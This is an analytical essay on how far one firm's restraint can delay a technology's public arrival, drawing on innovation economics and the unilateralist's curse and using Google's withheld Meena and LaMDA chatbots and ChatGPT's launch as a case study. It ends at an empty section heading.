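# Can one cautious leader delay a technology? Incumbents that hold back and newcomers that release

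## How much delay one firm's restraint can cause

A leading firm sometimes withholds a technology from the public while smaller rivals are close to having it too. Google had a working chatbot, LaMDA, but did not release it. The public got the technology anyway in November 2022, when OpenAI, a much smaller company, launched ChatGPT. How much did Google's caution delay the technology's release, and how much delay can any single firm's caution cause?

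Deployment restraint means keeping a working technology from general use, whether for safety, reputation, revenue, law or cost. Since the 1960s, economists have argued over whether an incumbent (an established firm with revenue and a reputation to lose) or an entrant (a newcomer with little at stake in the market) has more reason to bring out something new. Philosophers have studied situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody. Neither literature is about delay itself, but together they provide most of what is needed to work out how much one firm's restraint can delay a technology.

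### Invention, ability and arrival

The time between an invention and its public use varies widely. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) traced nine processes for turning heavy oil into gasoline from the original idea to the first commercial plant. The average interval was 11 to 13 years, depending on which inventions he counted. Among 35 other products he examined, xerography took 13 years, the refrigerant Freon took one, and the fluorescent lamp took 79, from a French physicist's work in 1859 to the lamps that General Electric and Westinghouse sold in 1938. Enos acknowledged that his choice of a founding invention for each product was arbitrary, so the averages are rough.

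Almost none of those years were due to restraint. Nobody in 1870 had a fluorescent lamp ready to sell. People had to raise money, solve engineering problems, build plants and find customers, and in some cases other technologies had to be developed first. Restraint can only lengthen the time between the day a firm has a version it could release and the technology's arrival, meaning the day the public can first use it. If we measure from the invention instead, we will mistake years of engineering for delay caused by caution.

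The date when the firm could first have released the technology is also the hardest of the dates to establish. A prototype that impresses visitors may be too slow, too expensive or too unreliable to sell, and a firm that did not release it can later say either that it was unfinished or that the firm held it back on principle, depending on which account serves its interests.

### The delay rule

Start the clock at zero on the day the leader could release. Suppose it would hold the technology for *H* months if nobody else moved. Each rival *i* becomes able to release after *g*ᵢ months and then hesitates for *h*ᵢ months more. The public gets the technology from whoever moves earliest:

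arrival = the smallest of *H*, *g*₁ + *h*₁, *g*₂ + *h*₂, and so on.

If the leader had not held back, the technology would have arrived at month zero, so the month in which it actually arrives equals the counterfactual delay, the extra time caused by the leader's restraint. The next willing actor is the rival with the lowest sum of the time until it is able to release and the time it then hesitates. A rival that is able at month 6 but would hesitate for three years matters less than one that is able at month 20 and would release the same week.

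If a leader would hold for 36 months, and Rival A is ready at month 18 but hesitates for 4 months, the technology arrives at month 22, a delay of 22 months. Any planned wait of 22 months or more would have the same result, so the last 14 months of the leader's plan add no delay.

If there is also a Rival B that would release at month 26, it doesn't affect when the technology arrives as long as A releases at month 22. If A decides never to release, the technology arrives at month 26 instead, so A's restraint adds only 4 months. If B also decides never to release, the technology arrives at month 36, when the leader plans to release, and B's restraint adds another 10 months.

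The delay that one firm's restraint causes therefore depends on what other firms do. The leader's 22 months include the 4 that Rival A spent hesitating, and would have been 18 if A had not hesitated. A's restraint adds 4 months if the leader is also holding back, but none if the leader has already released. Anyone who claims that a firm's caution delayed a technology by two years is usually guessing what every other firm would have done in that time.

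The rule treats the rivals' release dates as known, which they never are. Suppose instead that the rivals act independently and each has the same chance of releasing in any month, with an average wait of 24 months. A leader prepared to hold for 36 months then gets an average delay of about 18.6 months against one rival, 11.4 against two and 4.8 against five. The delay shrinks even though no rival is faster than another, because the earliest of five dates tends to fall well before the average one.

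Another simplification is to count the rival's product as the same technology as the leader's. If Rival A releases something cruder at month 22, the public gets only part of what the leader withheld and may wait longer for the better version.

### What moves a rival's date

The leader's own conduct changes *g*ᵢ, the time a rival needs. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained that knowledge is hard to keep because using it productively reveals at least part of it, and employees who change firms take it with them. He thought legal property rights could be only a partial barrier.

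In AI, for example, Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built on it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, use this case to argue that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. A firm can thus hold back a product while publishing the research that helps rivals build it. In the worked example, papers that cut Rival A's development time from 18 months to 10 would cut the delay from 22 months to 14, even though the leader showed the same restraint.

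Learning that a technology works can be enough to help rivals catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but said little about how it had built it. Competitors now knew that the approach worked and turned their efforts to it. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek would presumably have needed longer if OpenAI had kept o1 to itself, so catch-up times measured after a release are better treated as a lower bound on *g*ᵢ for a leader that keeps quiet. A public demonstration without a release falls between release and secrecy, since rivals learn that the technology is possible but cannot examine it.

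If a firm gives outsiders no access to a model, rivals also cannot distill it, which means training their own models on its answers. As an example of distillation, Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its models.

Other factors also lengthen *g*ᵢ. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the economics of innovation, lists secrecy, patents and the large complementary investments that some discoveries require, but notes that patents offer rather little protection in many industries. In oil refining, the French inventor Eugene Houdry had strong patents on a catalytic process. When the process proved successful in 1936, two oil companies owned shares in it. Standard Oil of New Jersey and several others decided to invent around his patents instead of adopting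 his process, and by Enos's account they needed six years, which he considered quick. Standard Oil of Indiana had licensed its own patented refining process of 1913 so sparingly that others looked for a better one, and within a few years of 1920 four major alternatives were running.

Control of supplies or distribution can also lengthen the delay, because a rival with a finished product still needs parts to build it and a channel to sell it through. The longest leads that Arbel and Tokson mention, in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique for printing the finest computer chips), have lasted for decades. They depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can get by reading a paper, so a leader in such a field who held back might cause a very long delay.

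### Why incumbents wait longer than entrants

The analysis so far has taken *H* and *h*ᵢ as given. But firms choose these values, and an incumbent and an entrant have reason to choose differently for the same technology.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from its existing product and would earn 130 by replacing it with a new one, a gain of 30. An outsider with no sales would gain the whole 130 if it released the same product and made the old one obsolete. Arrow proved that an outsider has the larger incentive for inventions that lower the cost of production. If *P* is the monopolist's profit before the invention and *P′* its profit afterwards, the monopolist gains *P′* − *P*, while an inventor supplying a competitive industry can collect *P′* if the invention drives out the old method. He showed that when the improvement is too small to do that, the inventor collects less than *P′* but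 still has a larger incentive than the monopolist. Economists call this the replacement effect, since the incumbent is mostly replacing its own sales.

The result does not hold for every new product. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, note that a monopolist can gain more than a newcomer from adding a product that is merely different from its old one, because it can sell each product to different customers. If the new product is simply better than the old one, the monopolist cannot gain more than the newcomer.

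Arrow also assumes that nobody else can invent the new product, so his monopolist compares only the new profit with the old one. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Suppose the improvement is modest, so that the old product survives beside the new one, and an entrant is ready to take up the new product if the incumbent does not. Suppose also that the entrant would then earn 70 and the incumbent only 35 from the old product. The incumbent would earn 130 if it took up the new product itself, so it has 95 at stake, while the entrant has 70. If the two were bidding for a single patent on the new product, the incumbent would win because the threat of entry gives it more at stake. The argument works whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn between them, here 130 against 105. Investing or releasing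 early to keep a rival out is called pre-emption.

Gilbert acknowledges in his survey that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. These are that the highest spender is certain to get the patent, that the patent blocks every route into the market except the old technology, that the incumbent has no existing competitors, and that the two sides cannot make a deal afterwards. Salant (1982) objected to the last assumption in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, arguing that if firms may sell patent rights, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race.

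Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, dropped the assumption of certainty. In her model, spending on research raises a firm's chance of succeeding soon but does not guarantee success, and the incumbent keeps collecting its old profit until some firm succeeds. For the large improvement, which makes the old product worthless, the incumbent's own success is worth 30 to it if the entrant is sure to fail, and 130 if the entrant is sure to succeed, because the incumbent would then lose the old 100 anyway. When the entrant's chances are even, the incumbent's stake is roughly halfway between, at 80. The entrant's stake is 130 in every case, so the incumbent invests less than the entrant, and the replacement effect returns. Reinganum extended this conclusion to some smaller improvements, but not to all. Gilbert reports that when the old technology is a close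 substitute for the new, it is easy to construct cases in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate.

These models concern spending on research, but a firm with a finished product in the laboratory has already spent that money. The replacement effect still applies in full, because a release that adds 30 and puts 100 at risk is no more attractive once the research is done. The pre-emption argument applies less well. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent wins a patent that shuts the rival out, whereas a company that releases a chatbot shuts nobody out and, judging by o1, may bring its rivals closer. Early release pre-empts rivals only if it captures customers who then stay. Shapiro (2012) emphasizes in *Competition and Innovation* that where brand loyalty or the trouble of switching keeps customers in place, few sales are open to contest and the incentive to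 innovate is weak. An incumbent with loyal customers can therefore wait and see. Uncertainty, as in Reinganum's model, also matters, because an incumbent that does not know whether any rival is near gets another month of the old profit for every month it waits.

The hard disk drive industry's switch to smaller drives is closer to a release decision than to a patent race. Desktop computers in the 1980s used 5.25-inch drives, and the industry then moved to 3.5-inch ones. Engineers and managers at all the firms broadly agreed on where the technology was heading, so the timing was largely a choice, and incumbents were slower than entrants. In the working version of his study, Igami (2011) modeled firms that weigh the loss of old sales, the benefit of pre-empting rivals and the cost of the change, then re-ran the model with firms ignoring one of these at a time. The published version, *Estimating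 the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017), attributes at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants to the loss of old sales, even though incumbents had strong reasons to pre-empt and could make the change more cheaply than entrants. This is one industry, and the percentage depends on the model, but the result suggests that the replacement effect can outweigh pre-emption in practice, even where the reasons to pre-empt are strong.

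Reputational risk widens the difference between the incumbent and the entrant. If the new product has a one-in-four chance of failing in a way that makes the incumbent lose 40 of its existing 100, the expected loss is 10, and the gain from releasing drops from 30 to 20. The entrant has no existing business to damage. According to TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Google faced both problems in 2022, because a chatbot that confidently gave wrong answers would hurt a company people trusted for accuracy, and it was hard to see where the search advertisements would go.

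That account, written within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, also explains why such reasons weaken once a rival has released. The rival draws the criticism that would have fallen on the incumbent, the public learns to treat the product with some scepticism, and the incumbent now risks losing the market if it waits. *H* in the rule therefore depends on what rivals do. The leader that would have held for 36 months if nobody else released may follow within weeks if somebody does. Its later release doesn't change the date of arrival, which the rival has already set, but the leader's restraint tends to end for good once a rival releases.

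### When any one of several actors can release

Differences in revenue and reputation explain why some firms hold back for longer, but even without such differences or any selfishness, one actor may go ahead while others refrain. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take an irreversible step alone, and each estimates, with some honest error, whether the step would do good or harm. If it is harmful, most of them will probably see that and refrain, but the step will still happen if just one overestimates its value enough to act.

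If each of *n* actors independently favours release with probability *p*, then each refrains with probability 1 − *p*, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and somebody releases with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each actor independently has a probability *p* of 0.1 of releasing the technology, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one actor, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The chance rises because there are more actors, even though none is more reckless than the lone actor.

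In the original model, *p* depends on the size of the actors' errors. Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five.

By the same formula, if one of the ten actors binds itself never to release, the chance that any actor releases falls from 65% to 61%. In a group of five, the same commitment lowers the chance from 41% to 34%, and for an actor with no rivals, it lowers the chance from 10% to zero. As with release dates under the delay rule, removing one of many actors changes the result very little unless that actor was the most likely to release.

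Often one firm is more likely to release than the others. Bostrom and colleagues assume that all actors are equally well-intentioned and equally prone to error, but the entrant in the previous section has less revenue and reputation to protect than the incumbent. If four incumbents would each independently release with probability 0.1 and one entrant with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one of them releases is 67%. Perfect restraint by one incumbent lowers that chance only to 64%, while perfect restraint by the entrant lowers it to 34%.

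All these figures are based on the assumption that actors judge independently, so that knowing one actor's judgment would not help predict another's. This assumption is the weakest part of the model when the actors are firms in one industry, because they read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and worry about the same regulators. If ten firms always reached the same judgment, they would act as a single firm, and the chance of a release would be 10%, not 65%. Real cases must lie between these two figures.

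Several things make actors' decisions less independent, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend most of them as remedies. The actors can pool their data and reasoning before anyone decides. They can defer to a law or an established custom, or hold a vote among everyone able to act and abide by the result. Even without talking to each other, they can lower their own estimates, because an actor whose decision is the deciding one has probably overestimated. In one version of the model, an actor should proceed only if its estimate exceeds zero when it is alone, 0.54 when there are two actors, and 1, the size of a typical error, when there are four. A company seems unlikely to do this calculation. Laws seem more realistic, but Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to national law moves the problem from firms to countries, and the most permissive country then decides.

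People disagree about whether the unilateralist's curse is mostly harmful. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, since dissidents and mavericks began a good deal of what people now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have refused. They reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, starts from their admission. The dispute matters little for the length of a delay, because the arithmetic is the same for a release that does good. It implies that one firm's caution will rarely keep a benefit from the public for long either.

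The formula's more serious limit is that it ignores how the number of actors able to release a technology, and their willingness to do so, change over time. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out and he came to believe that Germany was likely to build a bomb, he decided that silence had become the greater danger and confided in colleagues. With the hydrogen bomb, the number of actors changed. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each chose to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine that objected to nuclear secrecy, worked out the mechanism for themselves and published it.

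## Google's unreleased chatbots and the launch of ChatGPT

More companies also became able to release a chatbot while Google kept its own from the public. When Google first described its chatbot in January 2020, the model was larger than any that OpenAI had published. By November 2022 OpenAI had caught up and launched ChatGPT, and several people who had wanted Google to move faster had left to build chatbots elsewhere.

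### From Meena to LaMDA

Much of what outsiders know about the early years comes from Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report that draws on current and former employees. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began a side project to build a chatbot that would imitate human conversation more closely than any before it. He and other researchers called it Meena and told nobody outside the company about it. Some colleagues were uneasy about such programs because Microsoft had released a chatbot called Tay in 2016 and had to withdraw it after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

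Google published a paper on Meena in January 2020 without releasing the chatbot. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. De Freitas, who published under the surname Adiwardana, wrote it with ten colleagues. Human judges marked each of Meena's replies on whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since a reply such as "that's nice" makes sense almost anywhere. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, against 86% for people and 56% for the best of the older chatbots in the same test. The judges were to count a factually wrong reply as not making sense, but the score did not measure accuracy separately or cover safety.

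Google described Meena publicly but did not let the public use it. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* on 28 January 2020 that Google was not releasing even a research demo for now, because of difficulties with safety and bias. They added that Google might share the trained model with researchers "in the coming months", but it never did.

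The Meena team asked Google's leaders for a limited release. OpenAI had recently done something similar with its language model GPT-2, giving researchers a version while holding back the full one. Google's leaders refused. According to Gaurav Nemade, then the chatbot's product manager, they said Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Chief executive Sundar Pichai had announced those principles in 2018 after staff protested against a military contract. Nemade worked on the chatbot until 2020, so the refusal probably came no later than that year.

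Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. The largest LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and Google trained it on nearly 40 times as many words. From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer users' questions, but executives would not approve a public demo. Late in 2020, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in a public dispute over a paper on the risks of such models. She said Google had fired her, and Google denied it.

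In May 2021 Pichai played recordings at Google's annual conference of LaMDA answering questions, first as Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared the recordings only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. The accompanying announcement, *LaMDA*, mentioned plans to build conversation into more products but gave no date for public access.

When De Freitas and Shazeer were preparing to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated a chatbot company, Character Technologies, that November. In a video interview posted in January 2023, Shazeer said that the chatbot had "caused a bit of a stir" at Google and that the two had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

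### The months before and after ChatGPT

Google apparently came close to releasing a version of LaMDA at a conference in May 2022. The only named source for the plan is Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google. He later told reporters that the company had considered the release but dropped the idea when his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient began to cause controversy internally. Google fired him that year after he published his conversations with the chatbot, and said that his concerns lacked merit.

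Google did announce an improved LaMDA at the conference, along with an app called AI Test Kitchen that would let people outside the company try it. Pichai said Google would open access over the following months while it assessed feedback from AI researchers, social scientists and human rights experts, according to Engadget's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model*. This staged release may have been what remained of the plan Lemoine described, or the plan all along.

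Google took a small first step on 25 August 2022. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that members of the public could request access and that Google would admit small groups of American users at first. These users could talk to LaMDA only through three guided demos, which Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* described. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to explore it in the imagination. In another, LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks, and in the third, it held a conversation about dogs. In October 2022 a post by Google (2022) still described finding information through ordinary conversation as something for the future, with "lots of work to be done" first.

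OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Anyone could open an account and type whatever they liked. More than a million people signed up within six days, Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*.

About two weeks later, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup because it faced much more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* added that he and Pichai feared a chatbot's mistakes would also damage trust in the company's other products. Dean said Google wanted language models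 to become more prominent in its products, but The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that the technology would stay mostly out of sight for the time being, for example helping to spot searches by people who might need personal help.

That position lasted a few weeks at most. By 21 December Google's leadership had declared a "code red", and one executive had called the response to ChatGPT make or break for the company, according to *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022). Pichai brought in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who held several meetings with executives that month.

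In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal Google presentation with new rules for releasing AI products. A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" would push the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted, according to the Khaleej Times version of the report. For some products, Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output, which it had previously aimed to prevent, according to the Deccan Herald version.

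On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot built partly on LaMDA's technology, and said that testers inside and outside the company were already using it. Two days later it showed Bard at an event in Paris. A Google manager wrote in a staff chat that the event was originally for an arts and culture anniversary, and that the head of search had turned it into an AI event about a month before. The US Department of Justice later published the chat as an antitrust exhibit. Bard opened to the public in the second half of March, less than four months after ChatGPT.

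### Why Google waited

The people involved disagree about why Google held the chatbot back, and most of them have an interest in the answer. Google's leaders cited safety and fairness for the refusal in 2020, and the company gave similar reasons in public statements in 2020 and 2021. In 2023, a spokesman added that the chatbot had gone through many reviews over the years and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons, which he did not list.

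Nemade later put more weight on the fear of embarrassment. In an interview for Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he said that leaders always had public relations in mind and that Tay remained a concern for the project. He thought OpenAI hardly cared about bad publicity and released what it considered reasonable, then worked through the problems with its users.

These two motives are hard to separate, because a chatbot that supports Hitler is both harmful and embarrassing. They become somewhat easier to tell apart once a rival has released a chatbot and drawn most of the criticism, because a company worried about embarrassment then has less reason to wait. A company worried about harm has less reason to change course, since a second faulty chatbot can still mislead people who never used the first, though the company can fairly say that holding back no longer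 keeps the technology from anyone. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google told its staff that it would accept more risk. That fits Nemade's explanation better than the official one, but doesn't rule out the official one.

Former insiders have said that Google held LaMDA back to protect its search business, though no Google executive has said so publicly. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind who worked at Google at the time, recalled that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics", according to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. They thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search. The other half considered it the future of search and were desperate to release it. Suleyman was in the second group and later ran AI at Microsoft, a Google competitor, so he has reason to make Google look timid. But employees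 also told the Wall Street Journal that executives feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

In recent years, Google has mainly attributed the delay to quality. Its spokesman said in 2023 that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day. In an interview for the podcast Cheeky Pint, which PPC Land dates to 7 April 2026, Pichai said that the version of LaMDA he had seen was much more toxic and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". The company had no complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. He also thought that Google had a higher bar than others for an acceptable product because it had long measured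 the quality of its search results.

Pichai had an obvious reason to say this three years after a rival beat him to it, but better evidence for his view predates ChatGPT. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) published their results in *LaMDA* in January 2022, when Google had no missed opportunity to explain away. After training to improve its accuracy, 73% of LaMDA's replies that contained factual claims had support from known sources. When LaMDA played Mount Everest in a test of educational use, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the testers could not trace to a source. It was also still far behind on safety compared with the people the researchers had hired for comparison. The researchers wrote that this was not the final version and described it as a recipe for eventual products.

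Poor quality doesn't fully explain why Google held LaMDA back, because Google later released Bard with similar faults. Bard's first previews contained factual errors, and the company said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. ChatGPT also gave confident answers that were badly wrong, and a million people signed up anyway. LaMDA fell short of a standard that Google had set for itself and could lower, so the wait was at least partly deployment restraint and not only unfinished engineering.

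### How long a delay Google caused

Under the delay rule, we can count the delay as ending with ChatGPT's launch if we set aside the less prominent chatbots of 2022. It starts on the day Google could first have released a chatbot, and accounts differ on when that was.

| When Google could first have released | Delay until ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2020, when Google described Meena but released no demo | 34 months |
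| End of 2020, the latest likely date for the refusal that Nemade described | 23 months |
| May 2021, when Pichai showed LaMDA on stage | 18 months |
| May 2022, when Google considered a release, according to Lemoine | 6½ months |
| Some time after November 2022, if LaMDA was as unready as Pichai said | None |

The two longest delays are for Meena, a much weaker product. It could keep up a conversation, but it had about a fiftieth of LaMDA's parameters, and its developers had not measured its factual accuracy separately. The Meena team had also asked only for a limited release, like OpenAI's release to researchers. If Google had agreed, most of the public would still not have had access, so the date of the request is at best the start of a process that could have led to a public chatbot later.

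May 2021 is probably too early to consider LaMDA ready for release. Google then had two recorded conversations that its researchers had put together in a few days, and Thoppilan and colleagues published their work on the system's safety and accuracy eight months later. De Freitas and Shazeer, who knew the system best, wanted a public demo around that time and may have thought it was ready, but they were also its most enthusiastic supporters.

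The May 2022 date is easier to defend, even though Lemoine is a disputed witness, because Google announced that month that people outside the company would soon talk to LaMDA. Google evidently considered the model fit for some contact with the public.

The nine months Pichai mentioned are most naturally read as running forward from ChatGPT's launch, to about the end of August 2023, and not as a delay that Google caused. He said on the podcast that "in the multiverse, somewhere else", Google had the product version of LaMDA and "probably shipped that nine months later or something like that". He was imagining a world in which OpenAI had not gone first. His comments at a conference in October 2025 support this reading. He said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*.

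If so, the remark gives *H* in the delay rule, the time Google would have held back. Counting from May 2022, *H* would have been between 15 and 16 months. ChatGPT arrived after six and a half months, so the last nine months of Google's wait caused no delay. Nemade believes Google would have withheld the technology indefinitely if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. He and Pichai disagree widely about *H*, but the delay is six and a half months on either view because OpenAI's launch ended it.

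Bard opened less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, so Google would presumably have taken at least five of those nine months by choice. The remark would matter more if Google had needed all nine to make the chatbot fit for release, because it then could not have launched before OpenAI, and its restraint would have delayed nothing. If Google had started the same hurried work in May 2022, it could have opened a chatbot around the end of August, which implies a delay of about three months. The true delay may be shorter, since Google had probably done some of the work before December, and by then it also had ChatGPT to learn from and the whole company's attention on the problem.

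For a chatbot of Bard's quality, the delay was therefore probably about three months or less, or up to six and a half months if LaMDA was already good enough in May 2022. Someone who thinks the LaMDA of 2021 was good enough could argue for up to 18 months. The chatbot that Google held back for years was cruder than ChatGPT, contrary to the common impression.

All these figures depend on LaMDA and ChatGPT being the same technology, which people dispute. Suleyman called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", and Kantrowitz considers it equal and perhaps better. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that Pichai and Dean told staff in December 2022 that Google had similar capabilities. In later comments, Pichai put LaMDA well behind. No published test seems to have compared the two directly. ChatGPT's early users had it write code and essays, while Thoppilan and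 colleagues tested LaMDA on conversation and a few roles such as recommending music. If LaMDA could do much less, Google's caution delayed a good conversational partner by a few months but did not delay the rest of what ChatGPT offered.

### How Google's papers and staff helped its rivals

Google withheld its chatbots but published much of the research needed to build one, including the transformer, the T in ChatGPT. In February 2023, Dean told the company's research division that OpenAI kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. His researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. At the same meeting, he told them to hold off sharing their work with outsiders. Google was by then about to release its own chatbot, so it had shared its research openly for most of the time it was withholding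 its chatbots.

The Meena paper also suggested how rivals could improve their own chatbots. Adiwardana and colleagues compared several versions of the model and found that the better a version predicted the next word of a conversation, the more sensible and specific its replies were. Prediction accounted for 93% of the variation in the judges' scores. Rivals could infer that better prediction alone might bring a chatbot near the human score, and they could check their progress without hiring judges because a computer can measure prediction automatically.

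Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, read a draft of the Meena paper before publication, and Adiwardana and Luong thanked him for his feedback. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, discussed the paper in his newsletter within a week of its publication and remarked on Google's decision to withhold the model (Clark, 2020). Google soon lost its lead in model size. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out later in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 67 times as many as Meena and more than the largest LaMDA.

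The LaMDA paper, which Thoppilan and colleagues published in January 2022, probably did little to speed up ChatGPT's arrival, because rivals had less to learn from it by then. It described in some detail how to build such a system. Google trained the largest version on 1,024 of its own chips for about 58 days, then improved it with a small amount of hand-labelled material, less than 0.001% of the original training data. This material included 8,000 conversations labelled for safety. A newcomer could conclude that making a chatbot better behaved was fairly cheap compared with training it. But OpenAI was already training its models on human feedback, and the LaMDA paper cited WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web.

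Nobody can say how many months Google's published research saved OpenAI. If it saved six, and Google had kept that research secret while holding LaMDA back from May 2022, the delay would have been about a year instead of six and a half months. The papers Google published since 2017 may well have shortened the delay more than its caution about products lengthened it.

Google's restraint also created rivals. De Freitas and Shazeer left because they could not release LaMDA, and their company, Character Technologies, released its software in 2022, within about a year of its incorporation. Suleyman, who was frustrated for the same reason, went on to co-found Inflection AI, another chatbot company. None of them joined OpenAI, so their departures did not bring ChatGPT forward, but they did limit how long Google could have kept chatbots from the public if OpenAI had never launched one. A leader that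 refuses to release a product for long enough may lose the people who built it, who already know how to build it again.

### Pre-emption and Google's reversal

Gilbert and Newbery's argument about pre-emption does not explain what Google did before November 2022. It implies that an incumbent under threat should move before the entrant, because the incumbent has more to lose. Few companies have had more to lose than Google, and it knew who might enter the market, since its researchers were citing OpenAI's work and two of them had left to start a competitor. Yet Google waited until OpenAI had launched, and its leaders kept defending the wait for two weeks after that.

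A defender of the argument could reply that a firm can only pre-empt a threat it recognises. Pichai suggested in the 2026 interview that Google had not fully recognised this one. He said that ChatGPT's importance "wasn't entirely fully obvious" even when OpenAI shipped it, and that Google may have missed a signal that OpenAI could see through its work with GitHub, the software platform that Microsoft owns. Each new GPT model was a more noticeable improvement for people who used it to write code. Elad Gil, an investor who took part in the interview, remembered the launch as quiet, and the host, John Collison, said it was clearly a surprise. This is closer to Reinganum's model, in which an incumbent does not know when a rival will succeed and keeps collecting its old profit in the meantime.

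The same model helps explain why Google reversed course. Before ChatGPT, releasing a chatbot would have put Google's search business at risk, and holding back protected it. Afterwards the search business was at risk whatever Google did. Pichai has said that he was excited when ChatGPT came out because he knew "the window had shifted". The public had shown that it would accept a chatbot that made mistakes, so releasing one presumably also carried less risk to Google's reputation. Both changes would push an incumbent towards release, and the evidence does not show which mattered more to Google.

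Google came closest to pre-emption in February 2023, with Microsoft as its target. It announced Bard the day before Microsoft presented a version of its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology built in. The announcement may have taken some attention from Microsoft, but it kept no one out of the market, and the public could not yet use Bard. The haste also hurt Google. In the staff chat about the Paris event, one Google employee called it "Not a confidence inspiring preso".

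Pichai seems to have doubted that being first mattered much. In an email to staff that month, he noted that some of Google's most successful products had not been the first of their kind and had earned users' trust over time. If he was right, an early release wins few customers permanently, and a company with a strong reputation can let a competitor go first without losing much. Microsoft's experience gave this view some support, since it had to limit the length of Bing's conversations after users reported disturbing replies.

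Even after Google stopped holding back its chatbot, it was careful about how the chatbot affected search. When employees asked in March 2023 why a chatbot's first big use should be search, Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Bard, told them that "Bard is not search", according to Fortune (2023). He described it as a creative companion, though he admitted that Google could not stop people from using it to search. A company that earns advertising money from search has good reason to present a chatbot this way, since a chatbot used alongside search replaces fewer searches. Microsoft was also large and established, but its search business was small and it sold workplace software that OpenAI's tools could improve. A separate report in Fortune (2023) noted that the benefits were less clear for Google. Microsoft, unlike Google, put a chatbot straight into its search engine.

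## The other chatbots of 2022 and a world without ChatGPT

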